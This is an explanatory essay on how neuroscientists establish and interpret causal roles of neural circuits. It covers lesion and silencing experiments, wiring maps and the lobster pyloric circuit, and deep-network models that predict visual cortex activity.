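One of the clearest real cases came from a laboratory accident. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Bence Ölveczky's group at Harvard trained rats to press a lever in a set rhythm. When the researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement, the rats could no longer do the task. During the injections, the researchers accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that part of it permanently. Ten days later, without any practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

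Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied this discrepancy in rats and zebra finches. The rats earned water by pressing the lever twice, with the interval between presses within 20 per cent of a target, usually 700 milliseconds. Each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements to time the presses.

In five trained rats, a small injection of muscimol into motor cortex severely disrupted the movements and their timing. In another five, activating motor cortex with light during the task also impaired performance, although the same light caused no visible movement in a resting rat. Yet in an earlier study from the same laboratory, rats with much larger permanent lesions of motor cortex still had the skill when they returned to the task 5 to 10 days later.

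The rats had no chance to practise the sequence after the damage, and each rat's movements kept the individual pattern they had before it. Their recovery therefore doesn't fit the explanation researchers usually give for recovery from brain damage, which is that other parts of the brain learn to do the task through practice.

The finch experiments showed why the two methods disagreed. Otchy and colleagues targeted an area called Nif, which sends excitation to HVC, the area thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds given muscimol in Nif typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or the songs of adults that have lost HVC. Leakage into HVC did not explain the effect, because the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect in five birds. The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. When these birds resumed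 singing two days after surgery, their songs were much as before.

It was unclear from this what had happened during the two days without song, so the researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current in freely moving birds while recording from HVC. They analysed the four of eleven birds that lost more than 80 per cent of the area. HVC's resting activity fell sharply and recovered over the following hours. The birds began singing again after a little over an hour on average, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC's activity during song had recovered by the third.

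Otchy and colleagues also modelled HVC as a chain of neurons that receives input from Nif. When they removed this input, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. The activity recovered once each neuron had adjusted its excitability to restore its usual level of firing. At first, the real birds also sang more slowly and broke off early, as the model predicted. However, the researchers say they cannot exclude other mechanisms of recovery.

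The groups were small, the investigators knew which treatment each animal had received, and the comparison in rats is mostly between two studies. The evidence from the finches is stronger because the recordings show HVC failing and recovering along with the song. It supports the conclusion that the birds can sing well without Nif, and that silencing Nif ruined the song by suddenly depriving HVC of excitation.

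Side effects can also start much closer to the target. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, experimenters used light to silence excitatory neurons in the upper layers of monkeys' primary visual cortex. Some untargeted neurons nearby became less active, while others became more active.

Anderson and Sternberg draw almost the opposite lesson from the work on rats and finches. They cite it as a warning about lesions, because an animal has days or weeks afterwards to compensate for the loss. In their view, a harmless lesion shows only that an area is not essential. The two readings are compatible. Nif had been supplying HVC with excitation, and HVC compensated for the loss. But the birds recovered their old songs within days and without practice, so HVC probably had not depended on Nif for information about how the song goes.

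### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues borrow the distinction between permissive and instructive roles from genetics. A circuit is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour requires the circuit's activity at that moment, but the circuit supplies no essential information for the computations or memories behind the behaviour. A circuit is instructive if it contributes essential information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif appears to be permissive for singing a song the bird already knows, but it may be instructive for other behaviour, since young birds need it to learn a song by imitation.

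Wolff and Ölveczky, two members of the team, later reviewed the methods in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018). They find the results hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network. Many areas in such a network could be permissive for the same behaviour, and briefly silencing each in turn would make every one of them seem responsible.

Anderson and Sternberg use a car to explain the difference between permissive and instructive roles. Petrol is permissive, because a car won't move without it but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so they conclude that experimenters need to increase a component's activity, as well as remove it, to find out which role it has.

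This test could give a different answer from Otchy and colleagues' definition. In their model, HVC's activity is slower without input from Nif. If extra input made the song faster, Nif would behave like the accelerator, even though HVC needs no information about the notes from it. The definition based on information is more useful for finding where a computation takes place.

Another way to separate the two roles is to vary how long the silencing lasts. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023) silenced the primary visual cortex in mice that had to detect low-contrast visual stimuli. Brief silencing made the mice much worse at the task, but their performance recovered during persistent silencing. This fits a permissive role, but recovery during continued testing can also come from learning a new strategy, which is why Otchy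 and colleagues withheld practice.

### The dispute over the words

Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists misapply a phrase from formal logic and reach false conclusions as a result. In their example of correct use, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, meaning that every square has these properties and every polygon with them is a square. Experiments on neurons don't establish anything so general. According to Neurocritic (2018), in *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, the Yoshiharas count only three command neurons that meet the true criteria, one each in a lobster, *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. The Yoshiharas would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing".

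Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists have used "necessary" and "sufficient" for about 70 years as shorthand for the results of two experiments. A gene is necessary for a process if the process fails when the gene stops working. It is sufficient if increasing its activity makes the process happen to excess, or at an unusual time or place. Biologists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that its DNA could do anything alone in a test tube of water. Anderson and Sternberg say that changing the words only replaces one kind of shorthand with another.

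They are right about "indispensable". After the muscimol experiment, researchers would have called Nif indispensable, but birds without Nif can sing. "Inducing" is better than "sufficient" because it doesn't suggest that nothing else is needed.

Loose wording can mislead. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* (Bernard, 2020) describes a paper that found more cells died after a brain insult when a certain gene was missing. Its title called the gene's protein "neuroprotective". Readers would take that to mean the protein is a promising target for preventing cell death, but the experimenters had only compared cell death with and without it.

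Lindsay argues that sufficiency is always conditional. Researchers have called a brainstem structure sufficient for a mouse's cries, but the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Conditions inside the brain matter too. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit responds, so the effect of activating one area depends on the state of the areas that receive its signals. A laboratory with a slightly different set-up may therefore reach a different conclusion about the same cells. Lindsay argues that researchers should work out the conditions by combining sufficiency experiments with models of the whole process.

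Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, denies that the two tests explain behaviour, even when their results are correct. The tests establish a counterfactual dependence, meaning that the behaviour would have happened with this activity and would not have happened without it. An experimenter who evokes a behaviour has reproduced it in an artificial setting, and the animal may normally produce it another way. Ölveczky made a similar point in the *Nature* news article reprinted by Scientific American, saying that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does.

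Anderson and Sternberg don't try to settle what counts as understanding. They accept that astronomers worked out the laws of planetary motion without adding or removing a planet. But living systems contain so many correlated activities that researchers without causal tests can waste years on the wrong ones. Cancer researchers spent decades on changes such as the fluidity of cell membranes before genetic tests identified the genes that make cells cancerous. Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step, not a solution". Gomez-Marin's argument is therefore strongest against people who stop after those tests.

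### What "causal role shown" requires

To show that cells make a difference to a behaviour, an experimenter has to name the cells, the behaviour and the conditions, and demonstrate that changing the cells' activity changes the behaviour under those conditions. Claiming that the cells are a normal cause of the behaviour also requires evidence that they are active when it occurs naturally and that activating them in their usual pattern evokes it. Claiming that the behaviour depends on information from the cells requires ruling out a merely permissive role, for example by recording from downstream areas and checking whether the behaviour returns without practice.

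None of this identifies what the cells compute. The tinkerer who unplugs the vending machine's coin sensor stops the sales whether the machine counts up or down. (Jonas and Kording met the same limit when they disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time.)

The difficulty is greater with behaviour that has many causes. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* describes a hypothetical manipulation that makes rats press a lever less often for cocaine. It could work by changing the rats' attention, their motivation or the drug's effects on their bodies. A clinician could reasonably ignore which of these was responsible if the same treatment reduced cocaine use in patients with tolerable side effects. A researcher who wanted to know what the cells contribute would need further experiments, such as testing whether the rats also press less often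 for water.

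## Knowing every part and connection

Experiments that silence or activate cells do not show how the cells together produce a behaviour. Physiologists studying small invertebrate circuits hoped to find out by listing every neuron and connection, then deriving the behaviour from the lists. Researchers reach the endpoint "parts and wiring known" when they have the lists, including the properties of the cells and synapses, even if they have not derived the behaviour.

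### Selverston's criteria

Selverston (1980), in *Are central pattern generators understandable?*, set out criteria for central pattern generators, groups of neurons that produce rhythmic behaviour. His strategy has three steps:

1. Identify and characterise every neuron in the circuit.
2. Specify which neurons have synapses onto which others.
3. Analyse how the synapses behave and interact, including cases where the effect is not proportional to the input.

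These steps should give modellers enough information to simulate the circuit. If the simulation behaves like the real circuit, researchers can claim some understanding of it. Parker credits similar criteria to Peter Getting and others, and notes that philosophers have since repeated them in different terms.

It is hard to establish which neurons connect directly. Two neurons that regularly fire one after the other may be directly connected, but a third cell could also be driving both. Parker and Srivastava (2013), in *Dynamic systems approaches and levels of analysis in the nervous system*, say that researchers should ideally record and manipulate both cells at once. They add that people still routinely infer direct connections from timing alone and are sometimes wrong.

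Selverston doubted that the techniques of 1980 would ever give a complete understanding of any but the simplest pattern generators. The main obstacle was finding all the interneurons, the cells that connect other neurons. He wrote that without complete data, experimenters produced ad hoc explanations that usually proved wrong, and modellers made too many assumptions. The commentaries on his article included *Neuroethological analysis of central pattern generators* (1980) and Getting's *Central pattern generators can be understood*. Grillner (1980) asked the same question about a much larger nervous system in *Can mammalian pattern generators be understood?*

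Thirty years later Selverston was more optimistic. In *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits* (2010), he wrote that researchers had described a reasonable number of these circuits in enough detail to make a mechanistic explanation possible.

### Deriving a rhythm from its parts

One of the best-studied examples is the pyloric circuit, which drives rhythmic movements of a lobster's foregut. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) describe a simplified version with three kinds of neuron. A pacemaker group fires in bursts without needing input. A single neuron called LP and five to eight neurons called PY follow it. The synapses between the three kinds are all inhibitory, yet the circuit produces a repeating sequence of bursts:

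1. The pacemaker fires and inhibits LP and PY.
2. When its burst ends, both rebound from the inhibition, and LP starts firing first.
3. PY starts firing later and also inhibits LP.
4. The pacemaker fires again and silences both.

The firing order depends partly on the speed of the synapses. The pacemaker inhibits each follower through a fast synapse and a slow one, and a cell can rebound sooner from fast inhibition. In some of Prinz and colleagues' simulated circuits, LP received mainly slow inhibition and PY mainly fast inhibition, and PY fired before LP.

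The main attraction of knowing every part and connection is that a researcher can then say what the circuit would have done if the parts had been different, which is van Bree's test of understanding. Parker and Srivastava add a practical reason to know the parts. Very different parts can generate similar activity, so a description of the activity is a poor guide to which part a treatment should change.

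### The philosophers' version

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver apply a similar standard to models. On their view, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. The model may omit some details and simplify others.

The vending machine owner's forecasts fail this test because the weather and the day of the week correspond to nothing inside the machine. A model with a stored number that rises by 50 passes if the machine has a memory that holds such a number and each coin changes it. Some work on dynamical systems takes the opposite view, that a model explains a system if it describes the phenomenon and predicts what happens next. Parker and Srivastava cite Kaplan and Craver as critics of this view.

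Listing all the parts of a mechanism requires a way to decide what counts as a part. Craver's test is mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism of a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and changing the behaviour changes what the part does. In the vending machine, breaking the coin sensor prevents sales, and making a purchase changes the sensor's state. A light that flickers during each sale fails the test because removing it makes no difference to sales. The building's power station fails too, because although cutting the power stops the machine, buying crisps has no noticeable effect on the station.

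In a laboratory, "changing the behaviour" usually means getting the animal to perform a task and recording from the cells. This adds information to an experiment that only silences them, but the test still includes cells that only permit the behaviour. Nif, for example, counts as part of the mechanism of a zebra finch's song if its activity changes when the bird sings. Under normal conditions, the test would also miss a backup cell that stays silent until another cell fails.

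### The amount of work

According to Parker, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute, a brain research institute in Seattle, calculated that fully characterising the direct connectivity of a system with 1,000 interacting components would take 2,000 years.

Koch used Bell's number, which counts the ways of dividing a set of things into groups. Three components can be divided in five ways, because they can all be together, all be separate, or form one of three pairs with the remaining component alone. For ten components the number is already 115,975. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains that Koch combined these numbers with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, and arrived at about 10 million years for the 2 million neurons he considered in the visual cortex.

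The calculation assumes that every component interacts with every other, which Parker calls a straw man. Neurons connect to particular partners. Even if researchers had to check every possible one-way connection between 1,000 neurons, they would have 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 to check. Doubling the number of neurons would roughly quadruple that figure, so the work grows faster than the number of neurons but far more slowly than Bell's number. Researchers also don't have to check the pairs one at a time, because one set of electron micrographs can show all the synapses in a piece of tissue.

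Koch's figure is therefore a poor estimate of how long a wiring map takes. It is more relevant to the cells' physiology, since several cells active together may have effects that testing them in pairs could not reveal. Parker and Srivastava thought in 2013 that a detailed characterisation was impossible for more than a few tens of components. Nervous systems use over 200 transmitter substances, and at least 143 genes encode the family of ion channels that respond to voltage, so two cells of the same type may still behave differently.

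Koch suggested that modules could make the problem manageable. If ten components form two separate modules of five, the components within each module can be grouped in 52 ways and the two modules in 2 ways, which makes 106 possible groupings instead of the 115,975 for ten components without modules. But researchers have to find the modules first, and a familiar pattern of connections may not have its usual function. Parker and Srivastava cite circuits in which two cells that inhibit each other fire together, although one might expect them to fire alternately.

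### What the worm's map leaves out

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be an easy case, since it has only 302 neurons, arranged similarly from one worm to the next. White and colleagues mapped its nervous system in 1986, but in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), Varshney, Chen and colleagues found the published wiring diagrams "neither accurate nor complete and self-consistent". They used White's materials and additional electron micrographs to assemble a new version, which covers chemical synapses and gap junctions, the channels through which current passes directly between cells. Someone who requires an accurate map would therefore not say that the worm's wiring was fully known in 1986.

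Researchers also disagree about how much the map can reveal about function, and Varshney and colleagues still called the answer unclear. A wiring diagram shows where synapses are, but not how strongly each one acts at a given moment, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. It also omits neuromodulators, many of which reach cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. Prinz and colleagues note that the lobster's pyloric circuit produces many different patterns when experimenters apply different modulators, although its wiring stays the same.

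A wiring diagram that included the strength of every synapse would still not be enough to predict a circuit's activity. Prinz and colleagues simulated several circuits with identical synaptic strengths but different neurons. One produced the normal sequence of bursts, while in another the LP neuron fired continuously and the pacemaker and PY neuron stayed silent.

People may also fail to see what a circuit does even when they have all the data. *Neural system prediction and identification challenge* describes a trial in which 20 mathematicians, engineers, physicists and biologists tried to work out the functions of small simulated networks. They knew all the connections and all the activity, and could run experiments on the networks. Only one participant came close, and only for a network of seven neurons. The networks were artificial puzzles with no animal behaviour as a clue, so real circuits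 may be easier in that respect.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even a complete description of one animal's circuit may not apply to the next animal. Degeneracy can come from backup cells, but the same cells with different settings can also produce the same function. Prinz and colleagues used their model of the pyloric circuit to test how much these settings can differ while the function stays the same.

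The model has three neurons, one of each kind, and seven synapses. Prinz and colleagues tried six strengths for each of the three synapses onto PY and five for each of the other four. The weakest setting was zero, or no synapse, and the strongest was 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), enough to control the receiving cell almost completely. This gave 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths. They combined each set with 5 versions of the pacemaker, 5 of LP and 6 of PY, which made 20,250,000 circuits.

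About 20 per cent of the circuits (4,047,375) produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then kept only those that also matched the rhythm of real lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A circuit had to fall within two standard deviations of the average for 99 lobsters on every feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

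These circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths, from absent to maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. When Prinz and colleagues selected circuits within 10 per cent of a chosen example on all 15 features, most synapses still varied over the full range.

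The 2.2 per cent is a share of the settings that Prinz and colleagues chose to try, so it does not estimate how much real lobsters differ. The model also leaves out two types of neuron, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer circuits might pass if they had to respond properly to neuromodulators. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs, Selverston and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that animals' circuits really vary this much. As evidence of variation between animals, Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which the same identified neuron had several times as much of some membrane currents in one animal as in another.

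If real circuits vary like this, averaging measurements from different animals can produce a description of a circuit that would not work. Suppose a rhythm appears only when the strengths of two synapses multiply to 12. One animal has strengths of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Averaging them gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so a circuit with those strengths would have no rhythm.

Even in a degenerate circuit, some settings matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 versions of the pyloric model that had different settings but similar output. These versions tolerated changes in synaptic conductances better than changes in the neurons' own membrane conductances, which a wiring map does not show.

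### What a map is good for

A connectome can rule out explanations of behaviour even if it doesn't provide one. If no chain of synapses leads from one cell to another, the first cannot drive the second through synapses, and any theory that requires it to do so is false. The fly's connectome has helped researchers narrow down theories of motion vision in this way. The only participant who came close in the puzzle trial did so by studying the table of connections before looking at any activity, but the same strategy failed on the other networks.

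A map also makes simulation possible. Prinz and colleagues could simulate 20 million circuits because earlier physiologists had worked out which pyloric neurons connect to which. The successful circuits share a general plan, in which a pacemaker inhibits other cells and they fire when the inhibition ends. That plan may be enough for a researcher who wants to know why lobsters have this rhythm, but predicting how a particular lobster will respond to a drug probably requires knowing the settings of that animal's circuit.

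### Why the endpoint recedes

Better methods bring researchers closer to a complete list of a circuit's parts and connections, but they also reveal more things that might belong on it. Parker names several that neuroscientists have identified over the last few decades, including glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), changes in synapses with use, and ephaptic signals, in which the electric field around one neuron affects its neighbours without a synapse. A list of neurons and synapses that once seemed complete therefore no longer does.

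The mutual manipulability test does not settle which parts belong to a circuit, because more parts pass it as instruments improve and experimenters can detect smaller effects. Someone studying a microprocessor has an easier task, because a complete wiring map exists and the chip's designers settled what the parts were.

Researchers can fix the endpoint beforehand by deciding which features of the behaviour they want to explain, how accurately and under what conditions. For the pyloric rhythm, they might use the 15 features and the ranges that Prinz and colleagues measured. The cycle then has to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds, so they could leave out a glial cell that changes its length by a millisecond. If they later ask how the rhythm survives a change in temperature or a new modulator, they may have to put the cell back.

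## Predicting a circuit's activity

Some modellers try to predict a circuit's activity without a complete list of its parts. They record from the circuit while an animal sees or does many things, fit a model to most of the recordings, and check how well it predicts the rest. They reach the endpoint "activity predicted" when the model predicts responses to new inputs as well as the noise in the data allows. The model's parts need not correspond to neurons or synapses.

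Most of this work is on vision, because experimenters can control what an animal sees and show it thousands of images in a session. The usual model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units. A computer adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network's output matches the recorded neural activity.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron rarely responds identically to the same image twice. A model whose only input is the image cannot predict the difference, so even a perfect one falls short of a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the noise ceiling.

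To estimate the ceiling, experimenters show some images repeatedly. Suppose a neuron's responses on one occasion correlate at 0.6 with its responses to the same images on another. This figure is the reliability of the responses. If the noise is independent each time, 60 per cent of the variance comes from the images and 40 per cent from everything else. A perfect model predicts all of the first part and none of the second. With the total variance set to 1, its predictions have a variance of 0.6 and a covariance of 0.6 with the responses, so the correlation is

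0.6 / (√0.6 × √1) = √0.6 ≈ 0.77.

A model that reaches 0.45 has therefore achieved 0.45 / 0.77, or about 58 per cent, of what is possible.

The same model scores lower on explained variance. It explains 0.45² ≈ 0.20 of the variance, which is 34 per cent of the 0.60 that is explainable. Papers differ in which measure they report, so anyone comparing two models has to check.

Averaging over repeats also changes the raw score. If the experimenter shows each image ten times and averages the responses, the noise variance falls from 0.4 to 0.04 and the ceiling rises to about 0.97. The correlation for the same model rises from 0.45 to about 0.56.

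Scores also depend on which neurons the researchers include. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* reports recordings from 29,608 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice, but analyses only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. This is reasonable, since responses that are mostly noise can't properly test a prediction. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) instead keeps only neurons whose average responses correlate with the model's predictions at more than 0.4, which leaves 84 per cent of those recorded in monkeys' V1 and 52 per cent in V4, a later visual area. That makes sense for experiments that need trustworthy models, but high scores for the selected neurons can't show that the model predicts the activity of V4 as a whole.

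### Three tests of a forecast

The vending machine's owner can forecast sales for another ordinary Friday, for the day of a street festival, or for the day after somebody replaces the coin sensor. A model of visual cortex can face similar tests, from weakest to strongest:

1. *New stimuli of the same kind*, such as unseen clips of natural video for a model fitted to natural video.
2. *Stimuli of a new kind*, such as moving dots.
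3. *Interventions on the circuit*, such as silencing some of its cells.

A model can pass the first test for the wrong reason. Suppose a neuron responds to edges, and edges in natural video usually come with changes in brightness. A model that responds to brightness would predict the neuron's activity well on that video but fail on an edge between two equally bright colours. The last test is close to van Bree's criterion for understanding, since it requires predicting what the circuit would do if its parts were different.

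### A model of mouse visual cortex

The MICrONS project recorded from a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. Because the mapping destroys the tissue and nobody can record from it again, the project also needed a model of the neurons' responses. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes a network with four modules. One uses eye tracking to estimate what the mouse sees, and another takes in its running and pupil size. The core, which holds most of the network's capacity, turns the video into a large set of visual features. For each neuron, a readout module adds up the features at one place in the visual field, with weights fitted to that neuron.

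Wang and colleagues trained the core on more than 900 minutes of natural video and the responses of about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze it and fitted only the other modules to four new mice. With less than 30 minutes of data from each new mouse, the median neuron's score passed 0.65 of the noise ceiling in all four. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data.

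The model also did well on drifting striped patches, which were not in its training. After 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, it predicted responses to the patches with a median score above 0.55. It also reproduced classical measurements. For the 11 per cent of neurons that the model rated most selective for orientation, the preferred angle in the model typically differed from the one in the mouse by 4 degrees.

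In the MICrONS mouse, Wang and colleagues trained their model on 33 to 53 minutes of data per scan, and its median score on new natural videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across scans. Squaring these scores shows that the model explained roughly 34 to 58 per cent of the explainable variance. This is a large improvement on its predecessors, but the model has not reached the endpoint even for the weakest of the three tests. It also covers only excitatory neurons in mice that watch a screen without performing a task.

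The strongest test is predicting what happens when cells are silenced, and the model cannot do this because its neurons are only outputs and do not send signals to one another. If an experimenter silenced a thousand cells in the mouse, the cells they normally excite would respond differently, but deleting the same thousand from the model would leave the rest unchanged. A network whose units and connections stand for particular cells and synapses, like the one researchers built from the fly's connectome, can at least make a prediction that an experimenter could check.

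*OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026), a much larger successor, trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. In the main track of Sensorium 2023, a public competition to predict activity in mouse visual cortex, its model scored 0.33, compared with 0.29 for the original winner. These scores are correlations with single responses, without any correction for noise, so they cannot be compared with the earlier figure of 0.76.

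Willeke and colleagues found that enlarging the model beyond 80 million parameters hardly improved its predictions, while adding recordings continued to improve them. They conclude that the predictions are limited by a lack of data. If so, neuroscientists could get much closer to predicting the visual cortex's activity by recording more, without any new idea about how it works.

### Images designed to drive a neuron

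If a model has captured what a neuron responds to, a computer can use it to design an image that should drive the neuron strongly. Experimenters can then show the image to the animal. Bashivan and colleagues did this in 2019 with neurons in monkeys' visual area V4.

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023), in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, tried to make predictive models smaller. They recorded V4 responses to about 78,000 images in three monkeys and built a network with 60 million parameters, which explained 60 per cent of the explainable variance in the median neuron. They then trained a much smaller network to imitate the large network's responses to 12 million images, and removed the units that contributed least. This produced a separate compact model for each neuron, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters, and these models still explained 55 per cent of the explainable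 variance. The small network explained only 11 per cent when trained directly on the recordings, so the researchers needed the large model to get the small ones.

In later sessions, images designed with the compact models drove V4 neurons about 2.5 times as strongly as randomly chosen ones. The models had predicted that these images would also beat the best natural images from a bank of 500,000, but the two sets did about equally well. The models captured what the neurons prefer but overestimated their responses to unnatural images. Another test changed an ordinary image so slightly that it looked much the same. The models correctly predicted which changes would raise a neuron's response and which would lower it, although there are countless ways to alter an image by that amount.

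Cowley and colleagues call these experiments causal tests. They do establish that the image causes the response, but the experimenters changed only the input, not the circuit, so the experiments count as tests with a new kind of stimulus.

Designed images can also lead to discoveries. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search for the images that make a neuron most and least active. It reports that both sets show coherent combinations of features, so a low response can also carry specific information about the image.

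### Why stop at prediction?

Prediction is easier to judge than most of the other endpoints. Two laboratories can score their models on the same unseen recordings, as the Sensorium competitors did, without first agreeing on what a mechanism is.

Predicting a circuit's activity can also show that people understand it less well than they thought. Physiologists have studied V1 for decades and can describe many of its neurons as filters for edges at a particular angle. But Cadena, Denfield and colleagues wrote in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) that the best models of V1 still predicted responses to natural images "quite poorly". V1's responses to stripes were therefore not enough to conclude that people understood it.

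A related argument for prediction is that it doesn't limit researchers to features they can name. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) points out that when physiologists label a neuron as selective for faces or tools, they can choose only from categories they have thought of. A neuron may respond to a combination of features that has no name. The label also doesn't explain how the brain detects a face from light on the retina, whereas a network that starts from the pixels has to perform every step.

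Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo helped to popularise networks trained to recognise objects as models of monkeys' visual areas. Whether such a network explains anything depends on how closely its parts must match the brain's. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), Cao and Yamins proposed a looser version of Kaplan and Craver's standard in 2024. It allows abstraction, so a model's internal structure need not be identical to the brain's. Their example of a model that meets this standard is a deep network for the ventral visual pathway, the series of areas that primates use to recognise objects. Allowing abstraction seems right, since every useful model leaves something out. But the looser standard still requires some correspondence between the model's internal structure and the brain's, and a good prediction score doesn't establish that.

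### Similar scores, different models

Networks that work in different ways can make nearly the same predictions. Bowers and colleagues raised this objection to models of human vision in 2023. Schaeffer and colleagues had given a similar warning in 2022 about networks that develop grid cells, because the grid cells turned out to depend on the modellers' choices.

*Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that networks with only four convolutional layers (layers that detect the same features everywhere in an image) predicted responses in mouse visual cortex at least as well as some networks with more than a hundred layers. We can therefore infer little from these scores about how many steps the mouse's brain takes.

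Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*. They trained eight networks on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, changing only the part that processes the images. Then they tested how easily a simple decoder could read visual information from each network's internal activity. Two of the networks predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. But when the decoder had to pick the angle of a striped pattern from eight options, it was right 78 per cent of the time with the first network and 61 per cent with the second.

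Lima and colleagues also found that the networks with better predictions tended to contain more decodable information about orientation and contrast. The strength of this relationship is uncertain because they tested only eight networks, but the result suggests that prediction scores partly reflect what is inside a model. Harder tests would probably eliminate more candidates, but they could never eliminate all but one, just as forecasting the vending machine's sales could never show whether it counts up or down.

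In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) inspected the MICrONS model in a similar way, showing it drifting patterns and studying its units as a physiologist would study cells. A middle stage of the network grouped the patterns much as mouse V1 does. But one group of units in the early layers stayed strongly active whatever the pattern, and nothing in the mouse's retina behaves like that. At the output, too many units responded only briefly. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin". Wang and colleagues trained it only to match the recorded neurons, and nothing in that training required it to develop a realistic retina. The mismatch doesn't make its predictions worse, but it does mean that the model's layers can't be treated as a map of the mouse's visual system.

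### One black box for another

Even if only one model fitted the data, it might be as hard to understand as the brain. Thompson describes this complaint with an example from hearing. A researcher who suspects that neurons combine pitch and timing can build that idea into a model, and the idea gains support if the model scores well. A network trained to classify sounds may score higher, but nobody designed its features, so its score supports no particular idea about hearing, and the researcher now doesn't understand the network or the brain. Someone with a perfect simulator of a microprocessor would be in the same position, even if the simulator passed all three tests.

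It may be unreasonable to ask for more than a prediction of the circuit's activity. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that a programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects. The network's makers can inspect all of its millions of parameters after training and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

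Lillicrap and Kording think that people can understand only what they can describe compactly. In noughts and crosses, three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, because each added rule leaves a great deal still to learn. Lillicrap and Kording expect most human abilities to be like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could work this out from a general principle. A brain that knows millions of such facts must store them, and a short description of the brain would have to leave most of them out.

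The recipe for a network can be short. For an artificial network, it consists of the architecture (which units can connect to which), the training objective, and the learning rule that changes the parameters. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the brain also has a recipe, in its anatomy and the rules by which its synapses change. The inherited part can contain at most about 6 billion bits, the size of the human genome, and much of that is redundant. They therefore suggest that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

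This is a good reason to study learning, but it replaces the original question with how the circuit came to be as it is. Two networks trained with the same recipe from different random starting points can end up with different parameters, so an experimenter could not tell from the recipe which units to silence. The argument also doesn't apply to every circuit. Lillicrap and Kording accept that compact models are possible where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns. The lobster's pyloric rhythm is probably another example.

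Visual cortex may be somewhere in between. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), the *Nature* version of their work, Cowley and colleagues report strong compression for V1 and for IT, a late visual area, as well as V4. The compact V4 models in the preprint had a median of 164 filters, few enough to draw in one diagram. Examining one that detects dots gave the researchers a hypothesis about the circuit that physiologists can test. The work shows that a model can predict well and still be small enough to study, but it doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, because each compact model stands in for a single neuron and cannot recognise a cat.

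### Stricter tests

Several researchers now want models to be tested on more than prediction. Lima and colleagues would add probes of a model's internal activity to the usual scores. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should pass if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than one animal's differ from another's.

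To apply the test to internal activity, researchers choose a measure of similarity and calculate it for every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. They compare the two sets of results statistically. The model passes if the sets do not differ significantly and the model is not systematically less similar to the animals than they are to one another.

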